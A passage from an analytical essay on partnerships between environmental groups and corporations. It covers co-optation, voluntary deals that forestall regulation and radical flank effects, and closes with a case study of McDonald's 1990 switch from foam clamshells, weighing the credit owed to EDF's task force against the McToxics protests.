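This is good evidence that a group's reputation can protect its partner from other critics. But the other groups may have stopped protesting because someone they trusted had truthfully told them that the company was improving. To tell whether the companies deserved the legitimacy they gained, the study would also need to track their pollution.

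Odziemkowska and Zhu (2025), in *How Social Movements Catalyze Firm Innovation*, come somewhat closer by looking at patents. They compared matched companies in a sample of 500 large American ones and found that both protest and collaboration led to more innovation on climate issues. Protest produced patents close to what a company already knew how to do, while collaboration brought in more distant knowledge. That is a benefit in Gamson's sense, though patents don't necessarily reduce pollution. But when collaboration followed a conflict, both had less effect, and Odziemkowska and Zhu suggest that such companies may be looking for legitimacy more than for new ideas. A partnership that a company enters while it is under attack, as McDonald's did with EDF, therefore deserves closer scrutiny.

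### People who move between the two sides

Critics also worry about personal ties between environmental groups and companies. LeBaron points out that Antony Burgmans, a non-executive director of BP, also sat on the board of WWF International. Mattera writes that companies infiltrated the more moderate groups by giving them money and getting seats on their boards. A member of the Walton family was a trustee of EDF while it was working with Walmart.

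A clearer example comes from a leaked Mobil Foundation document that Bertrand and colleagues describe. In it, staff listed the "Benefits to Mobil" of most of the grants they proposed for 1994. One recipient was the National Safety Council, an accident-prevention nonprofit with a Mobil employee on its board. The staff noted with satisfaction that in 1989 Mobil had got the board to pass a resolution against requiring alternative fuels, such as methanol, until studies showed that they reduced deaths, illnesses or injuries.

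A tie of this kind amounts to co-optation if the group's position changes after the appointment, or if its staff go easy on a company because they hope to work there. If the company changes after it hires an environmentalist, the influence has run the other way, as it did in Tennessee. Dowie's complaint about the Clinton years doesn't quite fit either pattern. Environmentalists took jobs in the administration and were bitterly disappointed when it gave in to industry. They gained acceptance without benefits, but their disappointment suggests that they kept their goals. There is little evidence beyond such cases, because the statistical studies track grants, comments, protests and patents but not people's careers.

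### Voluntary deals that forestall regulation

The most serious charge is that a successful partnership can do harm because, if a few well-known companies clean up voluntarily, the public may lose interest in a law that would bind all companies. Mattera thought that companies' green measures might be genuine but inadequate, and might be meant mainly to prevent stricter regulation.

Lyon and the economist John Maxwell have studied this possibility with formal models. As a simplified example, suppose that a law would cut pollution by 100 tons, and that environmentalists think a campaign is worth the effort only if it cuts more than 30 tons. They will campaign for the law. Now suppose that the companies volunteer to cut 75 tons. The law would then add only 25 tons, so the environmentalists don't campaign, and the companies avoid having to cut the last 25 tons.

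In this example, the companies have forestalled the law, but the environmentalists still get more than the law would have given them, 75 tons instead of 70. That result depends on the companies keeping their promise. The environmentalists lose if the companies exaggerate the 75 tons or slip back after the campaign ends. They also lose if the companies' competitors go on polluting as before, which a law would have prevented.

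If companies are forestalling regulation, we would expect them to make their offers when a law looks likely, and lawmakers to cite those offers as a reason to drop it. Evidence against the claim would be that the law passed anyway, or that the companies campaigned for it. FedEx and Dell both asked for rules on matters where they had already acted, and Mattera himself reports that ten large companies formed a coalition with environmental groups in January 2007 to seek federal limits on greenhouse gases. However, a company that supports a law may also hope to weaken it.

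Suckling also described how an insider group can endanger existing rules while it bargains for better ones, even without a voluntary deal. He thought the large groups had made a strategic mistake by presenting a new climate law as the alternative to regulation under the existing Clean Air Act. Opponents concluded that regulating under the Act was a bad idea, and friendly senators felt free to trade away its powers for conservative votes.

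It is hard to prove that a private deal forestalled regulation, because the harm is the absence of a law, and a bill may fail for many other reasons. Lyon's view that private deals are most useful where politics has blocked regulation seems right, but the people who judge whether regulation is blocked are often the ones negotiating the deal, which gives them a reason to conclude that it is.

### Groups that refuse the money

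Tom Murray, EDF's vice president for corporate partnerships, replied to LeBaron in the comments below her article. He agreed with her headline about business cash but thought it short-sighted to object to working with companies at all.

*Hall of Mirrors* can't show whether EDF's rule against taking partners' money works, because every nonprofit in the sample had accepted at least one grant from a corporate foundation. The researchers had no groups that always refused such money for comparison. One grant is also a poor measure of dependence. The Center for Biological Diversity, which commented on the most rules, had taken at least one, yet it was among Hari's firmest supporters. The researchers left out direct gifts from companies and large gifts from executives because they couldn't trace them. They also matched foundations to companies by name, so they probably missed family foundations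 like the Waltons', the kind of money that raised doubts about EDF.

Refusing a partner's money removes one reason to go easy on it, but an unpaid group can still narrow its agenda, lend the company its reputation or help to forestall a law. Odziemkowska and McDonnell's results suggest that refusing money might even make a group's reputation more valuable to a company, since a partner known for authenticity and conflict did more to quiet other critics. A group that takes no money and still sues polluters is likely to have that reputation. If it praises a company too early, it could do more damage than a group widely known to take company money.

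A better test would look only at groups that refuse corporate money and compare those with partnerships to those without, following the groups' campaigns and the companies' pollution for several years. Some groups, such as Greenpeace, would be hard to classify. Phil Radford, then the head of Greenpeace in the United States, wrote in his reply to Hari that it had never taken corporate money. But its activists persuaded Nike and Timberland to cancel contracts for leather linked to deforestation in the Amazon, and Greenpeace then agreed on a moratorium with the major ranching companies. Radford didn't object to working with companies as long as the group was independent and began with what the environment needed. Mattera likewise thought that groups should seek specific concessions and offer moderate praise when companies made them, but should never see themselves as partners. Both critics accept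 that environmentalists will negotiate with companies, but they disagree with EDF about how close the two sides should get and whether the company should help set the goal.

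## The argument that insiders and outsiders need each other

A third view is that EDF and its critics are both partly right. Moderate insiders do win real concessions, but only because more radical outsiders make it hard for companies to refuse, by threatening boycotts, lawsuits and bad press. The insiders then offer the companies a way out. If so, a movement with only insiders would get much less from its partners, and one with only outsiders would struggle to turn its pressure into workable agreements.

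### From civil rights to the environment

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s, while studying the American civil rights movement. It means the help or harm that radical groups bring to more moderate ones. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, Haines argued that Black radicals had helped the mainstream organizations, contrary to a popular belief that they had hurt the movement by provoking a white backlash.

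Haines's main evidence was figures he collected on the outside income of seven organizations from 1952 to 1970, according to Morgan's (1990) review of his book, *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*. The organizations ranged from the moderate National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), the most radical of the seven. The moderates' income generally rose from 1957 onwards, while SNCC's fell after 1965. Haines also noted that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965 during a racial crisis, and that these laws met demands moderates had been making for years.

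The income figures are weak, though. Haines had to estimate or leave blank 46% of them, and he had none for the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whose growing appeal was part of his argument. Donations to moderates might have risen simply because civil rights had become a more prominent cause.

Conner and Epstein (2007), in *Harnessing Purity and Pragmatism*, applied the idea to environmental groups. They quote Doug McAdam, another sociologist of the civil rights movement, as saying that mainstream support poured into the NAACP once the more radical Martin Luther King and his organization had appeared. When the Black Power movement emerged, white leaders became much more willing to meet King. He had been the radical alternative to the NAACP but was now the moderate one to Black Power, because a group's place in a movement depends on who else is in it.

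Conner and Epstein also argue that outsiders do work that insiders tend to neglect. Greenpeace, for instance, found that logging companies in the Democratic Republic of the Congo had given a village about $20,000 worth of sugar, salt and tools for its rights to a hardwood forest, where a single tree would sell for roughly $8,000. A group that depends on good relations with companies is less likely to look for such contracts.

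Insiders may also have trouble keeping their supporters. Nicholas Switanek, then a doctoral student at Stanford, classified more than 12,000 American environmental nonprofits by whether they worked with companies. He found that the groups working with companies failed at a higher rate between 1999 and 2006 than the others. He thought many people support a group partly to set themselves apart from the mainstream, which is harder when the group works with big business. The donor who left EDF after Krupp announced his plans would fit that explanation.

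In *Resources*, Thomas Lyon calls the two kinds of group good cops and bad cops. Good cops, such as EDF and the World Wildlife Fund, offer companies expertise and endorsements. Bad cops, such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network, threaten to harm companies that don't meet their demands. The Rainforest Action Network campaigned internationally for two years against Home Depot's sale of wood from old-growth forests. In 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by 2002. Lyon writes that both kinds of group turned increasingly to companies after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 1994, which made new environmental laws harder to pass.

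### What a threat is worth

An example shows how a threat by one group can help another. Suppose a furniture chain would lose $4 million by giving up timber from old forests. A moderate group offers it advice and an endorsement worth $1 million in extra sales. The chain refuses because it would end up $3 million worse off.

Now a radical group threatens a boycott that would cost the chain $10 million. The managers see a 50% chance of a boycott if they do nothing and no chance if they reach an agreement with the moderates, so refusing has an expected cost of $5 million. The moderates' offer hasn't changed, but accepting it is now worth $6 million to the chain, $1 million from the endorsement and $5 million from avoiding the boycott, so the chain gives up the timber.

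*Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron, Neale and Rao, 2016) sets out this logic in a formal model that builds on Baron (2012). Two companies compete to work with one moderate group, and a radical group attacks the company that loses. In the simplest version, each company offers concessions equal to the value of the moderates' help plus the harm it would avoid, or $6 million in the example. A company with no rival for the moderates' help could hold out for a cheaper deal.

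The model also implies that a moderate group that cares about what the whole movement achieves should pay half the cost of the radicals' campaign. Baron, Neale and Rao had people play the companies and activists in an online game about internet privacy. Players representing companies offered more when the threatened harm was greater, and those representing the moderates gave some of their resources to the radicals. But the instructions stated the payoffs, while a real company has to guess how much a boycott would hurt it. The game therefore doesn't show how often real threats are large enough to matter.

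The threat can fail, for example, if the managers think a boycott is unlikely. If they put the chance at only 20%, avoiding a boycott is worth $2 million and the whole agreement is worth $3 million. This is less than the $4 million cost of changing suppliers, so the chain refuses.

The moderates may also be unable to protect their partner. If an agreement would cut the chance of a boycott only from 50% to 30%, it again saves just $2 million, and the chain refuses. In 2004, the animal rights group PETA was negotiating with McDonald's over how its suppliers treated and killed animals when a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, attacked two McDonald's restaurants in California. PETA's cooperation had spared the company public criticism, but it didn't prevent the attacks.

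Another difficulty, according to Lyon, is that activists like to target companies that seem willing to change. Suppose the furniture chain's managers expect one concession to lead to new demands costing another $3 million. The agreement would then cost $7 million and bring in only $6 million. Lyon thinks a company must either keep giving in or build a reputation for never giving in, because any middle course is hard to sustain.

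### Hoffman's map of the movement

Andrew Hoffman, a professor at the University of Michigan, thought that two camps were too few to describe the movement. For a 2009 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he searched the websites of the 69 American environmental groups with the largest budgets for ties to companies, including joint projects, alliances and financial support. Of these groups, 44 had a total of 869 ties to 664 companies, an average of almost 20 per group, with a range of 1 to 102. The other 25 had none.

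He then sorted the groups into five roles by how central they were in this network and how many different industries they dealt with. A group was central if it had ties to companies that were themselves well connected.

| Role | Share of groups | Ties to companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | 36% | None | Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth |
| Captive | 32% | On the edge of the network, in few industries | Bat Conservation International, African Wildlife Foundation |
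| Mediator | 14% | Central, in many industries | EDF, The Nature Conservancy, Conservation International |
| Independent | 12% | On the edge, in many industries | Rainforest Action Network, Sierra Club |
| Bridge | 6% | Central, in few industries | Rainforest Alliance, Center for Clean Air Policy |

EDF was a mediator. Hoffman thought mediators were best placed to spread new practices among companies, and that their wide range of partners gave them some independence from any one industry. But he also thought their long, close ties put them at risk of co-optation. Isolates could state the movement's goals most strongly but had to rely on other groups to put those goals into practice.

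The groups with business ties had average budgets of $24.3 million, compared with $7.6 million for those without. Mediators averaged $56 million, or $36 million without The Nature Conservancy. Companies may prefer to work with large groups, which have more staff to run partnerships and are better known, so the gap is not evidence that companies paid for cooperation. EDF took no money from its partners.

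The roles describe whom a group deals with and are a poor guide to how hard it pushes companies. The Rainforest Action Network, which forced Home Depot to act, was an "independent" because it sat on the edge of the network and had ties to many industries. A "captive" was a group with few partners in few industries, whether or not those partners influenced it. Hoffman listed Greenpeace as an "isolate" that did not work with companies, but two years earlier Conner and Epstein had reported that it was working with Coca-Cola and General Electric. Hoffman also didn't measure whether any of the roles led to less pollution.

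Hoffman recommended that groups coordinate. An isolate such as Friends of the Earth could threaten to protest at an office supply company that sold too little recycled paper, and a mediator such as the World Resources Institute could help the company develop more. One organization can also do both jobs. When the utility TXU planned a series of coal plants in Texas in 2007, EDF protested and sued. After EDF was invited into the talks over the company's sale, it hired an investment bank as an adviser.

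However, supporters may object if a group changes roles. Greenpeace's members and employees were unhappy when it moved closer to companies in the mid-1990s. According to Hoffman, Greenpeace restored its confrontational image by storming the Brent Spar oil installation in front of the news media in 1995.

### Does the public like moderates more?

The argument so far is that radicals give moderates leverage by making the consequences of saying no worse. Radicals' behaviour might also help by making moderates seem reasonable in contrast. Researchers have studied this contrast effect much more than leverage, because they can test it by asking people what they think of each group.

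*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate one, whose description never changed. The first group held peaceful marches in some versions and used radical tactics in others. In the animal rights experiment, the radical group blocked traffic and poured animal blood and entrails on streets and delivery trucks. In the climate experiment, it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

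People who had read about radical tactics supported the moderate group slightly more than those who had not. Support was 5.25 against 5.01 in the animal rights experiment and 73.2 against 69.3 in the climate experiment, which used a different scale. Both differences are about a seventh of a standard deviation. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics also cut support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times the size of the moderates' gain.

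Radical goals without radical tactics did not increase support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues also found no loss of support for the wider cause. They acknowledge that describing the two groups one after the other probably made the contrast stronger than it would be in ordinary life. The moderate groups in the study also held demonstrations, so the result may not apply to an organization like EDF that negotiates with companies.

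The nonprofit Social Change Lab looked for the same effect during a real campaign. Just Stop Oil, a British group that wanted an end to new oil and gas licences, blocked the M25 motorway around London for a week in November 2022. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown the most tended to gain the most sympathy for Friends of the Earth. The study later appeared in Nature Sustainability as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024).

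The UN climate conference COP27 took place at the same time, so some people may have learned about both Just Stop Oil and Friends of the Earth because they had begun to follow climate news more closely. Social Change Lab replied that publicity from the conference should also have raised support for climate policy. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with more support for Friends of the Earth but not for climate policy, which makes the conference a less likely explanation. It also means that the protests won no measurable support for climate policy, and there were signs that they reduced support among people who were already sceptical.

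Other experiments have given mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies. In one, a violent faction raised support for the moderates, but in the other it only lowered support for the radicals. The largest experiment, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, used a representative sample of 8,001 French people, nearly three times as many as Simpson and colleagues had. Reading about protests that blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure made people less willing to support the activists, join the climate movement or back climate policies. The effect grew with the severity of the protest, and a more moderate group gained no support.

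Some studies find narrower damage. Joly reports a German survey experiment in which people disliked protests that obstructed the public, but the protests had no significant effect on support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme tactics put people off the activists but not the wider climate movement.

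The newest study, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the findings conflict. It used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments, and compared the moderate youth movement Fridays for Future with Last Generation, which blocked roads. For every ten additional articles about Last Generation in the previous 30 days, the odds of a comment being more favourable to Fridays for Future rose by 7% at left-leaning outlets and fell by 5% at right-leaning ones. The same protest can therefore help moderates with one audience and hurt them with another, so an average over both may show almost no effect.

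The gains didn't last. Over longer periods, coverage of Last Generation did less to raise support among left-leaning commenters than coverage of Fridays for Future itself did. Commenters are unusually engaged, so the split in the general public is probably smaller.

These studies suggest that contrast sometimes helps moderates a little, for a short time and mainly among people who already sympathize. They are weak evidence about leverage, because none measured what a company or government conceded. A boycott can cost a company money even if most people dislike the boycotters. Odziemkowska and McDonnell provide better evidence about leverage. They found that companies faced fewer protests and lawsuits after working with certain groups, which suggests that a partner can offer protection. Cases such as Home Depot also fit the theory, but people tend to remember the campaigns that succeeded.

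### When groups undercut one another

Radical protest can do harm that opinion surveys don't capture. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero policies, and that it made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue. The paper's conclusions were less certain about the group's effect on support for the climate movement and on the state's treatment of protesters. In July 2024, a court sentenced five of the group's activists to between four and five years in prison. Newspaper databases filed articles about the group under "Civil Unrest" more often than under any other subject. If the government responds to radicals with stricter protest laws, moderates who hold demonstrations have to obey those laws too.

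Moderates can also weaken the effect of radicals' pressure, because a company that can choose which activists to satisfy has a reason to pick the least demanding group that can still protect it. If a second moderate group offered the furniture chain the same protection from a boycott in return for a change that cost only $1 million, the chain would save $3 million by accepting, and most of the old-growth timber would stay on sale. Something similar may have happened in American forestry. When activists pressed timber companies to adopt the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council, the industry set up its own Sustainable Forestry Initiative, and several environmental groups took part.

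Radicals can also spoil a moderate group's deal. The office supplies chain Staples stopped buying from Asia Pulp and Paper, which critics accused of deforestation in Indonesia, and resumed only after the supplier promised to protect forests. Staples agreed to work with Greenpeace to check that the supplier kept its promise, but the Rainforest Action Network went on protesting at Staples stores. Baron, Neale and Rao argue that such protests make Greenpeace a more attractive partner. But Staples might also conclude that an agreement with Greenpeace doesn't stop the protests, and then the next company would offer less.

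Coordination could prevent some of this, and donors can arrange it by funding both sides, without direct contact between the groups. In 2013 the Tides Foundation gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to EDF and Greenpeace, among many others. However, William Barnett, a Stanford business professor quoted by Conner and Epstein, values the lack of coordination because it lets groups try different methods.

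Coordination between moderates and radicals can strengthen the moderates' leverage but weaken the contrast between the two groups. For leverage to work, the radicals should stop once the company has made a good enough offer, which is easiest if both groups have agreed in advance what offer would be enough. But contrast works only if the public sees the groups as separate. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, or even turn into a loss, if opponents can persuade people that the moderates and radicals are really one group. Publicly denouncing the radicals would probably help the moderates' image, but it would also make it harder for the moderates to promise a company that the protests will end.

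## Who changed McDonald's packaging

On 1 November 1990, three months after announcing a joint waste task force with EDF, McDonald's said it would stop selling burgers in plastic foam boxes. EDF became famous for the change, but community groups had been picketing McDonald's restaurants over the boxes since 1987. These groups have argued ever since that they forced the change and EDF took the credit.

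People from both sides later gave evidence about it under oath, because McDonald's sued two London activists for libel. Brian Lipsett, who had done research for the campaign against foam, testified for the activists in July 1994. Robert Langert, the company's director of environmental affairs and a former member of the task force, had testified for McDonald's four days earlier. Many of the transcripts are on McSpotlight (1994), a website critical of the company.

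### Three years of protest

McDonald's had adopted the foam box, or clamshell, partly to please environmentalists. In the early 1970s it packed its burgers in paperboard, and people complained about the trees used to make it. The company commissioned a comparison from the Stanford Research Institute, which preferred polystyrene foam. Foam took less energy to make, and the paperboard's coating made it almost impossible to recycle, according to a University of Michigan teaching case from WDI Publishing.

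On 1 August 1987 the local group Vermonters Organized for Cleanup picketed McDonald's restaurants in several Vermont towns, partly because manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, to puff up the foam packaging. Four days later McDonald's and the foam makers announced that they would stop using CFCs. The pickets are unlikely to have caused this so quickly, and EDF and other national groups had already been negotiating with the packaging companies. The replacement gas, HCFC-22, was a milder CFC under a new name. When the Washington Post exposed this in 1989, the national groups answered that they had refused to let the companies call it "not a CFC". Many campaigners therefore distrusted EDF before the task force existed.

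The Citizens Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, a national organization that helped people living near dumps and factories, took over the campaign in October 1987 and named it McToxics. The McToxics campaign began with more than 200 local protests. In his *witness statement*, Lipsett (1993) explained that the groups wanted companies to produce less waste in the first place and needed one conspicuous target. McDonald's was the country's largest user of foam packaging and prided itself on being a good corporate citizen.

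McDonald's first defended its foam packaging, then considered burning it. In 1988 Shelby Yastrow, the vice president who handled the issue, said he would like to buy an incinerator for every McDonald's. Greenpeace told residents of a Chicago suburb that the company was testing one nearby, and the residents forced it to close.

Local governments were a bigger threat. In EJnet's *McLibel Trial Testimony on Polystyrene* (1994), Lipsett named four that had banned foam food packaging: Freeport, Maine; Berkeley; Portland, Oregon; and Suffolk County, New York. Time's *One Big Mac Hold the Box* reported in 1990 that bans in Berkeley, Portland and Glen Cove, New York, had forced McDonald's to go back to paper there. About a dozen other cities had passed similar restrictions, and hundreds more towns had considered them. According to a transcript on McSpotlight, Lipsett also read the court a leaked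 plastics industry memo warning that 49 of the 50 states had restricted plastics or were considering it. That count included restrictions of every kind, so it overstates the danger to burger boxes.

Recycling gave the industry a way to keep foam legal. Hennepin County in Minnesota voted against a ban like those in Minneapolis and St. Paul and chose a recycling plan that plastics companies had promoted, according to a newsletter from their trade association, SPI. McDonald's also chose recycling. In 1989 Yastrow met the Clearinghouse at a hotel in Washington and told it that the company would recycle its foam. Lipsett testified that Yastrow also promised to fly local activists to the company's headquarters for a meeting. In return the Clearinghouse agreed not to picket the opening of the 10,000th McDonald's, in Dale City, Virginia. After the restaurant opened, the company refused to hold the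 meeting. The company's lawyer chose to skip this episode when questioning Langert about Lipsett's statement. If Lipsett was right, the outsiders gave up a real threat for a promise they couldn't enforce, which is the kind of bargain critics expect insiders to make.

The Clearinghouse then handed out labels with Yastrow's address and urged people to mail him their used foam. Children became some of the keenest campaigners. A fifth-grade class in New Jersey had started a group called Kids Against Pollution, which had 800 chapters by 1990. One high school student picketed the United Nations as "Ronald McToxic". Yastrow told Time that the company could return to paper but saw "no reason to change".

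The recycling scheme began in one restaurant in early 1989 and eventually reached about 1,000. Lipsett called it a public relations exercise. He wrote that one recycler, Superwood, had sent back a load of rotting foam with a bill of nearly $50,000 for odour and pest control. Langert denied that McDonald's had simply thrown the foam away. He said he had worked on the scheme almost full time and had seen the foam being recycled. But he conceded in testimony on McSpotlight that the scheme "did not turn out well". Customers couldn't tell which items were foam and left food and paper in the bins.

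### EDF's terms and a week of argument

EDF contacted McDonald's in 1989 to talk about solid waste, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Mac Attack on Solid Waste* (1991). In August 1990 they set up a six-month task force with four members from McDonald's and three from EDF. The Los Angeles Times' *McDonald's to Do Away With Foam Packages* described the terms. EDF would take no payment, and McDonald's could not use EDF's name for promotion. McDonald's did not have to follow EDF's advice, and the two sides had not agreed to write a joint report. EDF could leave if it thought the company was acting in bad faith. EDF's staff worked in the restaurants, in caps and aprons, to learn how the kitchens ran.

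Jackie Prince, an EDF scientist on the task force, later said EDF had worried that other groups would accuse it of "sleeping with the enemy", as Kellogg reported for the University of Michigan. Some did, and the Clearinghouse told its supporters to call EDF's toll-free number and object. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader complained that the project dealt with managing waste and ignored the pollution from making foam. The biologist Barry Commoner thought EDF had been compromised.

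In late October McDonald's told EDF it would extend foam recycling to all its restaurants. Krupp told Ed Rensi, the president of McDonald's USA, that he would publicly refuse to endorse the programme. EDF then argued against it by telephone and in meetings over four to six days that Yastrow called "very intense".

EDF argued for paper because customers carried 60% of the packages out of the restaurant, so even perfect sorting at every McDonald's would have captured only 40% of them. A thin paper wrap would suit the kitchens as well as foam did and would cut the bulk of all the packages by 90%, including those carried out.

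Krupp could withhold his approval of McDonald's plan to recycle foam, but he couldn't stop it. His approval mattered because the company was already under attack and needed someone credible to vouch for the plan. Yastrow said EDF had "added the sense of how this would be perceived in the environmental community".

Rensi announced the switch on 1 November. He said some studies had found foam environmentally sound, but "our customers just don't feel good about it". The first products to change accounted for 75% of the company's foam containers. Lipsett later wrote that McDonald's had promised to cut its solid waste by 90%, but that figure applied only to the volume of the packages being replaced.

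Estimates of the foam saved also need care. Meadows (1990), an environmental scientist and columnist, wrote that the decision would eliminate 37,500 tons of foam a year. Dieffenbach, in *Paperboard versus Polystyrene (PS) Foam Clamshell Containers*, put the company's entire use of polystyrene at 34,100 metric tons (almost exactly 37,500 American tons) and estimated that the switch would remove 18,200 of them. Meadows seems to have counted all the company's polystyrene, although the switch would eliminate only about half of it.

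### Was paper better than foam?

Commentators soon accused McDonald's of abandoning the better material to please the public. A Wall Street Journal column and a Forbes article headlined "McDonald's caves in" relied on a study by Franklin Associates, a consulting firm. Franklin had found that foam took 30% less energy than bleached paperboard and caused 46% less air pollution. But as the Christian Science Monitor's *Impact Studies Rouse Debate* pointed out, the study had compared foam with paperboard boxes. McDonald's was switching to a wrap that weighed only a third as much.

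By Franklin's figures, the foam box required 70% as much energy as the paperboard box and caused 54% as much air pollution. If the wrap's impact was proportional to its weight, its lower weight would put it at about 33% on both measures, below the foam. This estimate is rough because the wrap wasn't simply thin paperboard. It also contained a layer of plastic film, as the trade magazine PlasticsToday complained.

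Richard Denison, an EDF scientist on the task force, redid Franklin's calculation for the wrap. He found that the wrap used less energy than foam, produced less solid waste and put less pollution into air and water. He had an obvious interest in that answer, but a 1991 study that McDonald's commissioned from Franklin also favoured wraps, mainly because they took up much less space. In a statement for the libel trial, available on McSpotlight, McDonald's environmental director presented the switch as a result of this second study. That can't be right for the United States, where McDonald's had announced the switch in 1990.

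The best-known defence of foam, Hocking's *Science* article *Paper Versus Polystyrene*, was about cups. Hocking calculated that a paper cup weighed 10.1 grams and a foam one 1.5 grams. Making the paper cup used 33 grams of wood, at least as much oil and gas as the foam cup, and 36 times as much electricity. These figures are a good reason not to assume that paper is always better. They are much less relevant to a burger wrap, since the paper cup did badly largely because it needed over six times as much material as the foam one.

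The wrap was probably the better choice for burgers, but comparing total pounds of emissions treats every pollutant as equally harmful. Hocking also did not count the benzene and styrene from making foam or the dioxin from making paper. Denison himself admitted that paper had environmental problems. EDF's newsletter called the switch a "major victory" but the wrap only an "interim step", according to GlobaLens' *McDonald's (B2)* (1995).

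### The April 1991 plan and its results

The task force had set out only to recommend options, but in April 1991 it published a company-wide waste reduction policy and a plan with 42 initiatives. Langert testified that the two sides wrote the report together, which helps explain why it was so complimentary about McDonald's.

Customers could see some of the initiatives, such as brown paper bags and smaller napkins. Others changed how supplies reached the restaurants. McDonald's planned to ship meat in washable containers instead of plastic-lined cardboard, take the dividers out of boxes of cleaning supplies, and recycle the cardboard it still used. Many of the 42 initiatives were trials, including composting, refillable coffee mugs and drinks without lids. By June 1993 the list had grown to 80, and the company had introduced more than 40.

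McDonald's hoped the plan would eliminate at least 80% of the garbage from its 8,500 American restaurants. Before the changes began, the restaurants sent 2 million pounds a day to landfills and incinerators, according to the Roanoke Times' *McDonald's Out to Cut Garbage* (1991).

In 1999 the Environmental Defense Fund and McDonald's jointly announced their results for the decade. McDonald's had eliminated 150,000 tons of packaging, recycled a million tons of cardboard, and reduced restaurant waste by 30%. The partners named no outside auditor and gave no starting year for the 30%.

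The older figure of 2 million pounds a day, or 730 million pounds a year, can serve as a rough baseline. Over ten years, the packaging savings averaged 30 million pounds a year, about 4% of the baseline, and the recycled cardboard averaged 200 million pounds a year, or 27%. These shares would be lower if adjusted for the chain's growth to 12,500 restaurants, but cardboard would still account for most of the reduction. The 1999 announcement also linked the 30% to cardboard. So most of the improvement came from recycling boxes rather than from using less material, which EDF had preferred when it argued against recycling foam.

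The packaging total includes the clamshells, which may account for much of it. Dieffenbach's estimate works out to about 40 million pounds of polystyrene a year. That is more than the annual saving the partners reported, so they presumably subtracted the paper that replaced the polystyrene.

McDonald's saved money too, though perhaps less than publicity from the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) suggests. EDF's *McDonald's saves billions cutting waste* estimates the saving at $6 million a year.

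### The foam that stayed

Rensi's promise covered food packaging in the United States. McDonald's kept its foam coffee cups because it couldn't find a paper cup that protected customers' fingers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fast-Food Chains Feel Pressure to Get Rid of Plastic*. The Clearinghouse nevertheless declared victory and ended its campaign that November.

McDonald's kept the foam cups for more than 20 years. It agreed to replace them at its 14,000 American restaurants only after nearly three years of pressure from As You Sow, a group that works through shareholders (SEJ, *McDonald's to Replace Foam Beverage Cups with Paper*). Even then it kept foam cups for cold drinks in some American markets. It also kept using foam in places such as Hong Kong and the Philippines, according to CHEJ (2018), the Clearinghouse under its present name. In 2017 a shareholder proposal to phase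 out polystyrene won 32% of the vote. In January 2018, 27 years after the clamshell announcement, the company said it would stop using foam cups by the end of the year (As You Sow, *McDonald's to drop foam packaging by year's end*, 2018).

### Who removed the clamshell?

Within days, campaigners were angry that EDF had been given the credit. In *McDonalds Caves In to Pressure from Kids*, published in a newsletter for activists, Montague (1990) wrote that the New York Times had been "entirely misinformed" in crediting EDF, and that McDonald's had called EDF in "only at the bitter end". Lipsett testified, in a transcript on McSpotlight, that McDonald's attributed the decision to its meetings with EDF and would not accept that pressure from local groups had influenced it in any way. Krupp was more careful, saying that the task force had "helped to persuade" the company.

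McDonald's had a reason to prefer EDF's version, since admitting that the pickets had worked would have encouraged more of them. Langert also told his Michigan audience that the company did not want other corporations to think it was "caving in" to environmentalists. But neither partner has consistently denied the pressure. EDF's history of the project begins with it, and according to Kellogg's report of Langert and Prince's talk, the Ronald McToxic campaign helped convince executives that they had to deal with the company's waste.

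Lipsett went further and testified that without the campaign McDonald's would probably still have been using foam in the United States. He pointed to places abroad where the company had faced less pressure and kept its foam, such as Bavaria, where it was still using foam in 1991. This comparison can't show whether the campaign or EDF's task force caused the change, because the task force covered only the American restaurants, so both possible causes were missing abroad. Montague also claimed that the campaign had reached 25 countries, which makes the contrast less clear.

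The local bans are better evidence. McDonald's went back to paper in Berkeley, Portland and Glen Cove because the law required it, regardless of what EDF thought, so a law alone could clearly change the packaging. In the rest of the country, three years of protests had produced a recycling scheme and, by late October 1990, a plan to expand it, but no return to paper.

Switching was also easy. Burger King had never used foam boxes for burgers, Carl's Jr. had moved to cardboard in 1987, and an analyst told the Los Angeles Times that the cost would be negligible. Rensi admitted to the New York Times, in a remark Meadows quoted, that the company "already knew we could switch to paper and make money". EDF therefore can't have changed his mind by showing him that paper was affordable. McDonald's had been spending millions of dollars to fight bans on a material it knew it could replace, and it switched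 because it came to expect more trouble if it kept the foam.

The campaign caused most of that trouble, and without it McDonald's would have had little reason to bring in EDF. Langert told Makower in *Exit interview Bob Langert McDonald's* that his first environmental assignment, in 1988, was to "save the polystyrene clamshell". The company probably wouldn't have given up that aim if nobody had campaigned against the clamshell.

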